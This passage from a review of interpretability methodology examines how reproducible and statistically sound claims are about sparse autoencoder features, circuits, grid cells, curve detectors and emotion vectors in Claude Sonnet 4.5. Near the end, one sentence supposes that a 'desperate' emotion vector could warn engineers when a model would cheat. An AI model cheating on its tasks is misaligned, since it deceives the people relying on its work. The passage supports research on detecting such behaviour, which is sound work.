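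At least one of the features without a partner was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to the feature matched to it in the other autoencoder was only 0.10. A well-described feature may therefore be missing from the next run, and if a search finds no feature for a concept, another seed might have produced one.

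Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in another run 75% of the time. Paulo and Belrose found a lower rate, but with a different model, autoencoder size and matching rule. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or, less often, in almost none. Switching off unstable features damaged the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

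Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features still reflect something real, because different runs can describe the same region of activation space using different directions. In support of this, a classifier that learned to recognise the unstable directions in one autoencoder worked about as well on another. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would already contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The overlap between runs has to be judged against that figure. Even if the argument is right, it supports a claim about the region and not about any one feature in it.

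The results of causal analyses can also change when the data is resampled. A circuit is a small part of a network that is thought to produce a particular behaviour, and researchers usually find one by scoring every connection and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated such searches on three language models and three standard tasks, each time using one of 100 resampled versions of the data. The number of connections that two circuits shared, divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged 0.561. For two circuits of equal size, this means that they share about 72% of their connections.

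Changing the settings made a bigger difference. One task was to complete a sentence with a year later than the one already mentioned. For one model, searching with one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections, and searching with another produced a circuit of ten. Given these sizes, the reported overlap of 0.086 implies that the two circuits shared only three connections. Yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour fairly well may therefore be one of several that do.

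An overlap of 0.071 on another task is weaker evidence, because the circuits' outputs there differed from the model's on 69% of inputs, so neither search had found a good circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation may also come from connections with scores close to the cut-off, which a small change in the data can add or drop. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

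### Grid cells in trained networks

The longest argument about whether an emergent property holds across networks is about grid cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a set of points that form a triangular lattice across its surroundings. A place cell fires at one particular location. Researchers have suggested that grid cells arise from path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. If networks trained only on path integration developed grid cells, that would be good evidence for the idea.

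Several groups reported that grid-like units emerged in their neural networks. The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) notes that the grids in one early study were often square instead of triangular. It also mentions a concern that the grid-like units in a large navigation model were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Smoothed noise is the right null model because a random map with blobs of a similar size can easily look a little like a lattice.

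*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, by Li, Deng and Wang (2020), makes a much broader claim, extending to tasks unrelated to navigation. In the paper's own experiments, however, the grids depended heavily on the settings. In a path-integrating network, triangular grids appeared only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each training step. Faster training produced square grids. When the place cells that the network learned to predict covered only part of the room, no clear grid appeared, although the network learned the task very well.

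The non-spatial experiment used photographs and handwritten digits. Li, Deng and Wang first used an algorithm to lay the images out on a flat map with similar images close together. The network then learned to predict each image's position on the map, in the form of activity in 256 simulated place cells, so the task was still spatial. The researchers acknowledge that the units didn't form typical triangular grids. The units were instead active in separate spots. Shared visual features would be a simpler explanation for this pattern. If the map puts the threes in one cluster and the eights in another, a unit that responds to curved strokes on the right of a digit will be active in both places.

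In any network that receives images, units that respond to visual features can be mistaken for spatial cell types. Views from neighbouring positions in a room look alike, so a unit that responds to a poster on the wall will be active in one part of the room and silent elsewhere. Its activity, plotted on a floor plan, looks like that of a place cell. Comparing the network with an untrained one and with one trained on a different task would show whether training to navigate had produced such units.

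Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how general the result was by training path-integrating networks with many different settings. The networks almost always learned the task but almost never developed grid-like units. Such units appeared only in networks that learned to predict a particular kind of simulated place cell. Schaeffer and colleagues say that researchers had chosen and tuned this kind of cell to produce grids, and that the resulting units lacked important properties of real grid cells. The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) concludes that such models don't necessarily make useful predictions about the brain.

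Sorscher, Mel and colleagues make the opposing case in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They use a mathematical theory of how regular patterns form to explain when path-integrating networks develop triangular grids. One condition is that activations, like neurons' firing rates, can't be negative. On this view, it isn't surprising that networks that don't meet the conditions lack grids. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the mechanisms that produce the grids are unrelated to path integration and that researchers add them separately.

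The two sides are partly defending different claims. One claim is that learning to path-integrate is enough to produce grid cells. A single network that path-integrates well without them refutes this, and Schaeffer and colleagues found many. Another is that grids appear under certain conditions, which those networks refute only if they met the conditions. The two sides still dispute whether the conditions are plausible for a brain or were picked because they work. The 2026 review leans towards a role for path integration. It reports that training a network only to encode position efficiently can produce triangular grids, but adding path integration makes the grids line up with each other.

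The share of settings that give grids depends on which settings the researcher includes, so it can't settle the question. Adding a hundred unsuitable learning rates would make grids look rarer without changing the networks that have them. It is more useful to report which settings matter and whether anyone predicted this beforehand.

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) avoids the disputed place cells. Its network learns to predict what it will sense next from partly hidden observations and its own movements. The researchers trained it in 1,000 configurations, with ten levels each of noise, memory decay and the share of each observation that was hidden. Place-like units appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like units were more common with more noise and did not appear when much of the observation was hidden.

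The survey of 1,000 configurations is a far broader test than most, but its count of grid-like units depends heavily on the threshold for the grid score, which measures how well a unit's activity map matches a triangular lattice. In the network that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, 58 of the 2,048 units scored above 0.3, while 542 scored above 0.1. The survey used 0.1. The researchers argue that the lower threshold includes real grids that are distorted near the walls. That may be true, but we would also want to know how many smoothed random maps score above 0.1.

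The number of grid-like units also varied widely with the random seed. Across ten seeds, the average number of units above 0.3 was 30, with a standard deviation of 19.2. If each unit independently had the same small chance of becoming grid-like, the standard deviation would be about 5.4, so grid-like units tend to appear together in the same networks. The number of place-like units hardly varied (mean 299.4, standard deviation 4.9), as we might expect if such units require little more than observations that change smoothly from place to place, as they did in this simulated room.

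Variation this large makes single comparisons risky. Wang and colleagues removed the rule that each unit must either excite or inhibit all the units it feeds into, and the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. This drop is not decisive, because 3 is only 1.4 standard deviations below the ten-seed average of 30. The remaining units also had irregular stripes instead of lattices, which is further evidence that the rule matters. Comparing ten seeds with the rule to ten without it would show how much it matters.

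### Choices that the analyst makes

A grid-score threshold is one of many choices a researcher could reasonably make differently. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* uses the term "vibration of the effect" for how much a result changes with such arbitrary choices. When a result changes a lot, researchers can easily push it past a significance threshold without intending to. They often go back and forth between looking at the data and running tests until they no longer remember which came first.

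Someone looking for number units might choose among five layers, three thresholds, four sets of pictures and two ways of scaling the activations, which makes 120 possible analyses. If the network contains nothing of interest and each analysis has a 5% chance of a positive result, six of the 120 will be positive on average. A paper that reports only one of these six will look sound. A permutation test can allow for this, as it can for the choice of a layer, but only if the researcher has written down all the options.

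Researchers can often run all 120 analyses on a network and report every result, which also shows which choices matter. If number units appear at every threshold but with only one set of pictures, researchers should re-examine the pictures.

Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. The plan would fix the layer, the threshold, the pictures and the smallest effect worth reporting, so that nobody could adjust them afterwards. But anyone can download AlexNet and try an analysis in an afternoon, so a preregistered plan for studying it is weak evidence that the researcher hadn't already seen the results. A plan would be more convincing if it applied to networks that don't exist yet, such as ten to be trained from new random seeds after registration, or if a colleague held back a set of pictures until the plan was public.

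A preregistered analysis is still only one analysis, and a different threshold might have given a different answer. In a many-analyst study, several teams receive the same data and question, and each independently chooses how to answer it. The spread of their answers shows how much the conclusion depends on the analyst. To study number selectivity this way, the organisers could give each team the activations of 20 trained and 20 untrained networks for the same few thousand pictures, and ask how strongly the units respond to number and to the pictures' other properties. If the teams agreed on the effect sizes but not on how many units to call selective, they would be disagreeing about the definition of selectivity rather than about the network.

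## What standards have been proposed, and what does it take to meet them?

Two teams can agree on every effect size in a network and still disagree about whether the network represents number, because they use different criteria for what counts as a representation. Philosophers have proposed such criteria, while interpretability researchers have mostly concentrated on how to test and report a claim, whichever criteria it uses.

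### What should count as a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a layer's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, and matches each with an experiment:

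- Information: a probe predicts the property on new inputs.
- Use: an intervention makes probes less certain about the property without changing what they predict about other properties, and the network's output gets worse in the expected way.
- Misrepresentation: on an input where the network fails, an intervention moves the probes' predictions towards the correct value, and the output improves.

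A fall in performance is not enough to pass the second test. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Erasing information about grammatical number from the activations should bring both probabilities close to 50%. If the model instead produced "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, its performance might fall, but the intervention would have altered tense instead of number. Harding recommends also training probes for other properties and comparing any change in their predictions with the effect of random interventions of the same size.

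The third test applies to the model's mistakes. If a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb, moving those activations towards "noun" should make it classify the sentence as grammatical.

Measuring information can't reveal such errors. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms who reaches left for an object on the right, even though their internal state carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Probes have the same limitation. If a network's signal for number is always one too high, so that it answers "five" when shown four dots, a probe trained on the true numbers will learn to map the signal for five to four and will label every picture correctly.

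*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Harding's first two but drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representing something correctly or incorrectly does not by itself explain why a system succeeds or fails. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, raises the difficulty that an error has to be an error by the system's own standard, and a language model whose output looks wrong to us may still be predicting the next word well. The experiment is worth running even if these objections are right, because an intervention is unlikely to repair a specific mistake by accident.

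Calling something a belief requires more. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: its readings are mostly right on matters the model should know about.
- Coherence: they stay consistent when a sentence is reworded, negated or combined with another.
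- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works in every domain. A direction that means "true" for geography and "false" for arithmetic would fail.
- Use: it guides the model's output.

Accuracy or coherence alone is not enough. The truth probes described earlier were trained for one or the other, and both kinds failed when negated sentences were involved.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. A similar test would work for number, since the readings for the left and right halves of a dot picture should add up to the reading for the whole.

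Requiring accuracy is compatible with Harding's requirement that errors be possible, because a representation can be right most of the time and still be wrong occasionally. Systematically false beliefs are a harder case, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for them only after a method has proved reliable on true beliefs.

### Turning a claim into a test

To test any of these criteria, researchers need a prediction that an experiment could contradict. Leavitt and Morcos show how to get there by improving one hypothesis in four steps:

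1. Selective units are the foundation of how networks function. No result could refute this, because "foundation" is too vague.
2. If selectivity is important, we should find selective units. This could turn out false, but such units might also exist in a network that has no need of them.
3. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective units should lower accuracy.
4. Ablating units selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. If the network relies more on directions that combine many units, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single units.

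Most reports of number units test the second version. The fourth is much better. Leavitt and Morcos present its two experiments as separating necessity from sufficiency, but both are ablations, which they say elsewhere can't test sufficiency. A direction across many units may also carry more of a layer's variance than one unit does, so a fair comparison would remove the same amount of variance in each ablation.

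Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn claims about circuits into formal tests. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit on its own does better than the full model about as often as it does worse.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on an input is unrelated to how well the full model did.
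- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit does more damage than removing most connections that the researchers added at random.

They applied these to two circuits that programmers had built into small models and four that researchers had discovered.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
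| Naming the next variable in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two names (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Giving a later year (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A failure on one of these tests is more convincing than a pass, because a circuit passes by producing a non-significant result. Suppose a circuit does worse than the full model on 70% of inputs. Shi and colleagues tolerate anything between 40% and 60%, so it should fail the equivalence test. But under a binomial test at the 0.05 level, it would pass about 89% of the time with 20 inputs and almost never with 1,000. The minimality test also includes a Bonferroni correction, which makes it harder to show that a connection is unnecessary and therefore easier for a large circuit to pass. Nasr and colleagues' rule had the same problem with its "no significant effect" conditions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge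 that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

Their two other tests avoid this problem by comparing the circuit with random ones. A circuit passes one test if it is more faithful to the full model than at least 96 of 100 random circuits, and the other if removing it does more damage than removing at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits that failed every ideal test were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. They were still far from minimal, since about half the connections in the circuit for years and about a fifth of those in the circuit for names could be removed without much effect.

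In the damage test, the researchers replaced activations with those from an altered prompt. Removing either GPT-2 circuit this way did more damage than removing the entire model. They conclude that damage alone is not a good enough measure of a circuit.

### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* covers every kind of explanation, from probes to circuits, and sorts what can go wrong into four failure modes. This report adds the examples from research on number.

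| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, the sample or the settings, or ignores multiple comparisons | Comparing one trained network with one untrained one |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | Giving a unit one "preferred number" when its activation rises steadily with number |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Number, or density multiplied by area |
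| Mismatch with the claim | The researchers measured something other than what they claim | Calling selective units a number sense |

Better statistics can fix the first of these, and null models help a great deal with the last. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem. It defines an explanation's error as

error = average over questions of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

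where D measures how far apart two answers are. A question might be "What would this unit's activation be if the picture had two more dots?" If every dot is the same size, "the unit follows number" and "the unit follows total area" give the same answers and have the same error. Adding questions about pictures with a constant total area separates them. Removing questions never does, so a researcher can't solve the problem by narrowing the topic.

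The paper recommends that researchers take these steps:

1. State which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what kind of explanation they will accept, and how they will measure error.
2. Report how much error remains in the best explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and report all those that remain.
4. Measure how much the result varies across seeds, datasets and analysis choices.
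5. Compare it with explicit null models.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives they have not excluded.

This doesn't stop anyone from choosing the questions that favour their own explanation, but it lets readers see the choice.

### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Some studies combine many kinds of evidence instead of relying on one strict test. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave seven arguments that certain units in the image network InceptionV1 detect curves, although the network's training labels named only the contents of photographs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reported many of the experiments behind these arguments, on ten units in one layer. *Curve Circuits* (2021) added a hand-built version of the detectors.

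| Argument | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Images optimised to activate a unit show curves | The unit responds to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs | What weaker activations mean |
| Photographs that strongly activate it show curves | The response occurs only with artificial images | How many curves it misses |
| It responds to drawn curves of many sizes and colours | Colour, brightness or texture is the cause | Shapes that nobody drew |
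| As a photograph rotates, one unit's activation falls and the next unit's rises | Each unit responds to something different | Gaps in the range of orientations |
| Earlier line and curve detectors feed into it, with weights arranged along a curve | The response is a coincidence | Many small weights of unknown purpose |
| It feeds into detectors for circles and spirals | Later layers ignore it | How far the network's answers depend on it |
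| Units with hand-set weights respond much like the originals | The proposed algorithm is wrong | Natural photographs, since the comparison used drawn curves |

The arguments are stronger together than separately because they have different weaknesses. Chance is not a serious explanation for any of these results. Some drawn curves raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, an effect so large that correcting for multiple comparisons would make no difference. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that the units respond to any shape with the right orientation, by drawing angles and gradually rounding them. The maximum response increased as the shapes became rounder.

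The work has several statistical gaps, however. Cammarata alone labelled more than 800 photographs for one unit, without seeing its activations. Some photographs with no obvious curve still activated the unit. When the researchers visualised what had caused the response, they saw subtle curves, and suggested that the unit was better at finding curves than a person. They may be right, but under this interpretation an apparent false alarm can count as evidence that the unit detects curves. It would help to have a second person label the photographs, and to add curves of known faintness to photographs and check whether the unit responds to them.

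Base rates are a problem here too, because the unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves produced a weak response or none. Cammarata and colleagues decided against plotting precision and recall because labelling errors among the many weak responses would dominate the result. They instead report that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activation, a measure that gives more weight to strong responses. Suppose a unit's activation is 500 in 0.1% of cases, all of them curves, and 10 in another 5%, none of them curves. Curves then make up 2% of the cases in which the unit is active but half of its total activation. The 55% figure comes from one unit and has no confidence interval.

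The two 2020 articles also don't report the same tests on an untrained network or on random directions. Given how the weights are arranged, an untrained network is unlikely to produce such units. But random directions would be a useful check on the optimised images and the photographs, because people found patterns in most of BERT's random directions.

The articles also do not report how removing the units affects what the network recognises. Optimising an image shows that curves activate the units, which is causal evidence about their input but not about their effect on the network's output. By Harding's criteria, there is strong evidence that the units carry information about curves, the evidence that the network uses this information comes mainly from reading the weights, and misrepresentation is untested. Olah and colleagues describe their evidence that such units recur across networks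 as anecdotal.

Later work suggests that studying single units also missed some interpretable features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found that at least some units that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to such features.

### Emotion concepts in a deployed language model

Emotions are harder to draw and define than curves, and claims about them now concern models that many people use. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They report that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its output. They call this "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply that the model feels anything.

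They found a direction, or emotion vector, for each of 171 emotion words:

1. The model wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories per word, in each of which a character experienced that emotion.
2. The researchers averaged one layer's activations over each word's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all the words.
3. From each result they removed the directions that explained half of the variance in activations on emotionally neutral text.

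The third step reduces confounds, but the researchers say some probably remain. To check that the vectors didn't just respond to particular words, they varied a single number in otherwise nearly identical prompts, such as the dose of a painkiller that a user reports taking. The activations along the vectors changed with how dangerous the number was. This is good evidence that the vectors weren't just responding to wording, but a direction for danger would pass the same test as a direction for fear. *Does GPT-2 Have a Fear Direction*, a small experiment prompted by the study, left open whether the direction it found tracked fear or something broader, such as arousal or threat. Stories about calm people in danger and frightened people in safety would help separate fear from danger.

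To test for an effect on behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with these scores at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

These correlations are the extremes of a large set, so selection may account for some of their size. With 64 unrelated activities and 171 independent vectors, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.33 by chance. But the activities came from eight categories, such as "helpful" and "unsafe". If all the activities in a category behaved alike, the effective sample size would be eight, and the highest chance correlation would be about 0.84. The right baseline is between these figures, or lower, since vectors for similar emotions are unlikely to be independent. Calculating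 the correlations within each category would show how much the categories matter.

The steering experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers added a vector to the activations for half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with preference. Since all the vectors had the same strength, general disruption can't explain why some raised scores and others lowered them.

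However, if most of the 35 vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, a single direction for "good" and "bad" could produce the whole pattern, so the vectors may not be 35 separate confirmations. Steering with vectors for non-emotional praise and criticism, such as "useful" and "worthless", would test this. Steering might also change how the model interprets an activity, a possibility the researchers explore in an appendix.

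There is good evidence that the vectors meet Harding's information criterion, and the steering experiment shows that they can affect the output. To show that the model normally relies on them, researchers would need to remove the information and predict the particular change that follows. To test for misrepresentation, they could look for cases where activation along the "afraid" vector is low and the model reassures someone who has taken a dangerous dose. Raising the activation should then correct the answer without changing the model's answers to unrelated questions.

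The blog post *The Concept Is Not the State* objects that the method is circular. The model learned from human writing about emotion and then wrote the stories, so it is unsurprising that the vectors reflect human emotion categories. This objection weakens any argument based on the vectors' resemblance to human emotions. It is less effective against the steering results, because resemblance alone would not produce them.

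Replication is harder for a model that outsiders can't inspect. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, an attempt to repeat Anthropic's work on emotion vectors using the open model Llama 3.1 8B, points out that Anthropic released no code and studied only one closed model.

### Objections to strict standards

Some researchers worry that demanding tests too early would prevent discoveries. Olah and colleagues compare interpretability to early microscopy, in which the discovery of cells was qualitative but still changed science. *Dead Salmons* largely agrees, and exempts work meant to generate hypotheses from its framework. But strong conclusions from exploratory work still need testing. Olah and colleagues note that one of the founding claims of cell theory, about how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong. They defend the study of circuits partly because it is falsifiable, since anyone who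 understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

A more practical objection is the compute required, especially for large models, although many null models need no retraining, as *Dead Salmons* points out. In the emotion study, each steering vector required about 4,000 comparisons between activities, so testing 99 random vectors would take about 400,000 short prompts. That is not trivial, but the study had already used the model to write about 205,000 stories. Null models for sparse autoencoders take more compute, because researchers have to train a new autoencoder for each one.

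Sellam and colleagues argue that only claims about a training procedure need several seeds. Researchers can therefore still make claims about a single frontier model, even though training one ten times with different seeds is too expensive.

A third view is that an explanation only has to be useful. If activation along a "desperate" vector predicted when a model would cheat, engineers could use it as a warning whether or not it had anything to do with desperation. *Dead Salmons* accepts usefulness as a goal but points out that a benchmark of usefulness also needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty. The warning should at least do better than a rule based on the words in the prompt. The label also matters when conditions change. People can use a unit that tracks total area to count cells of equal size under a microscope, but someone who believes it tracks number will also trust it on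 cells of different sizes, where it fails.

The last objection is that several explanations may fit equally well, so no standard could pick out the true one. Simplicity is sometimes a reason to choose one, but not always. In the tiny network described earlier, units A and B both copy the input and either is enough to produce the output, so "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" are equally simple and equally incomplete. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the set of explanations that fit, which here means saying that either unit is sufficient. It argues that this should satisfy even someone who believes every network implements one true algorithm, because evidence that fits several algorithms can't show which is the true one. New interventions can shrink the set only if the remaining explanations predict different results.
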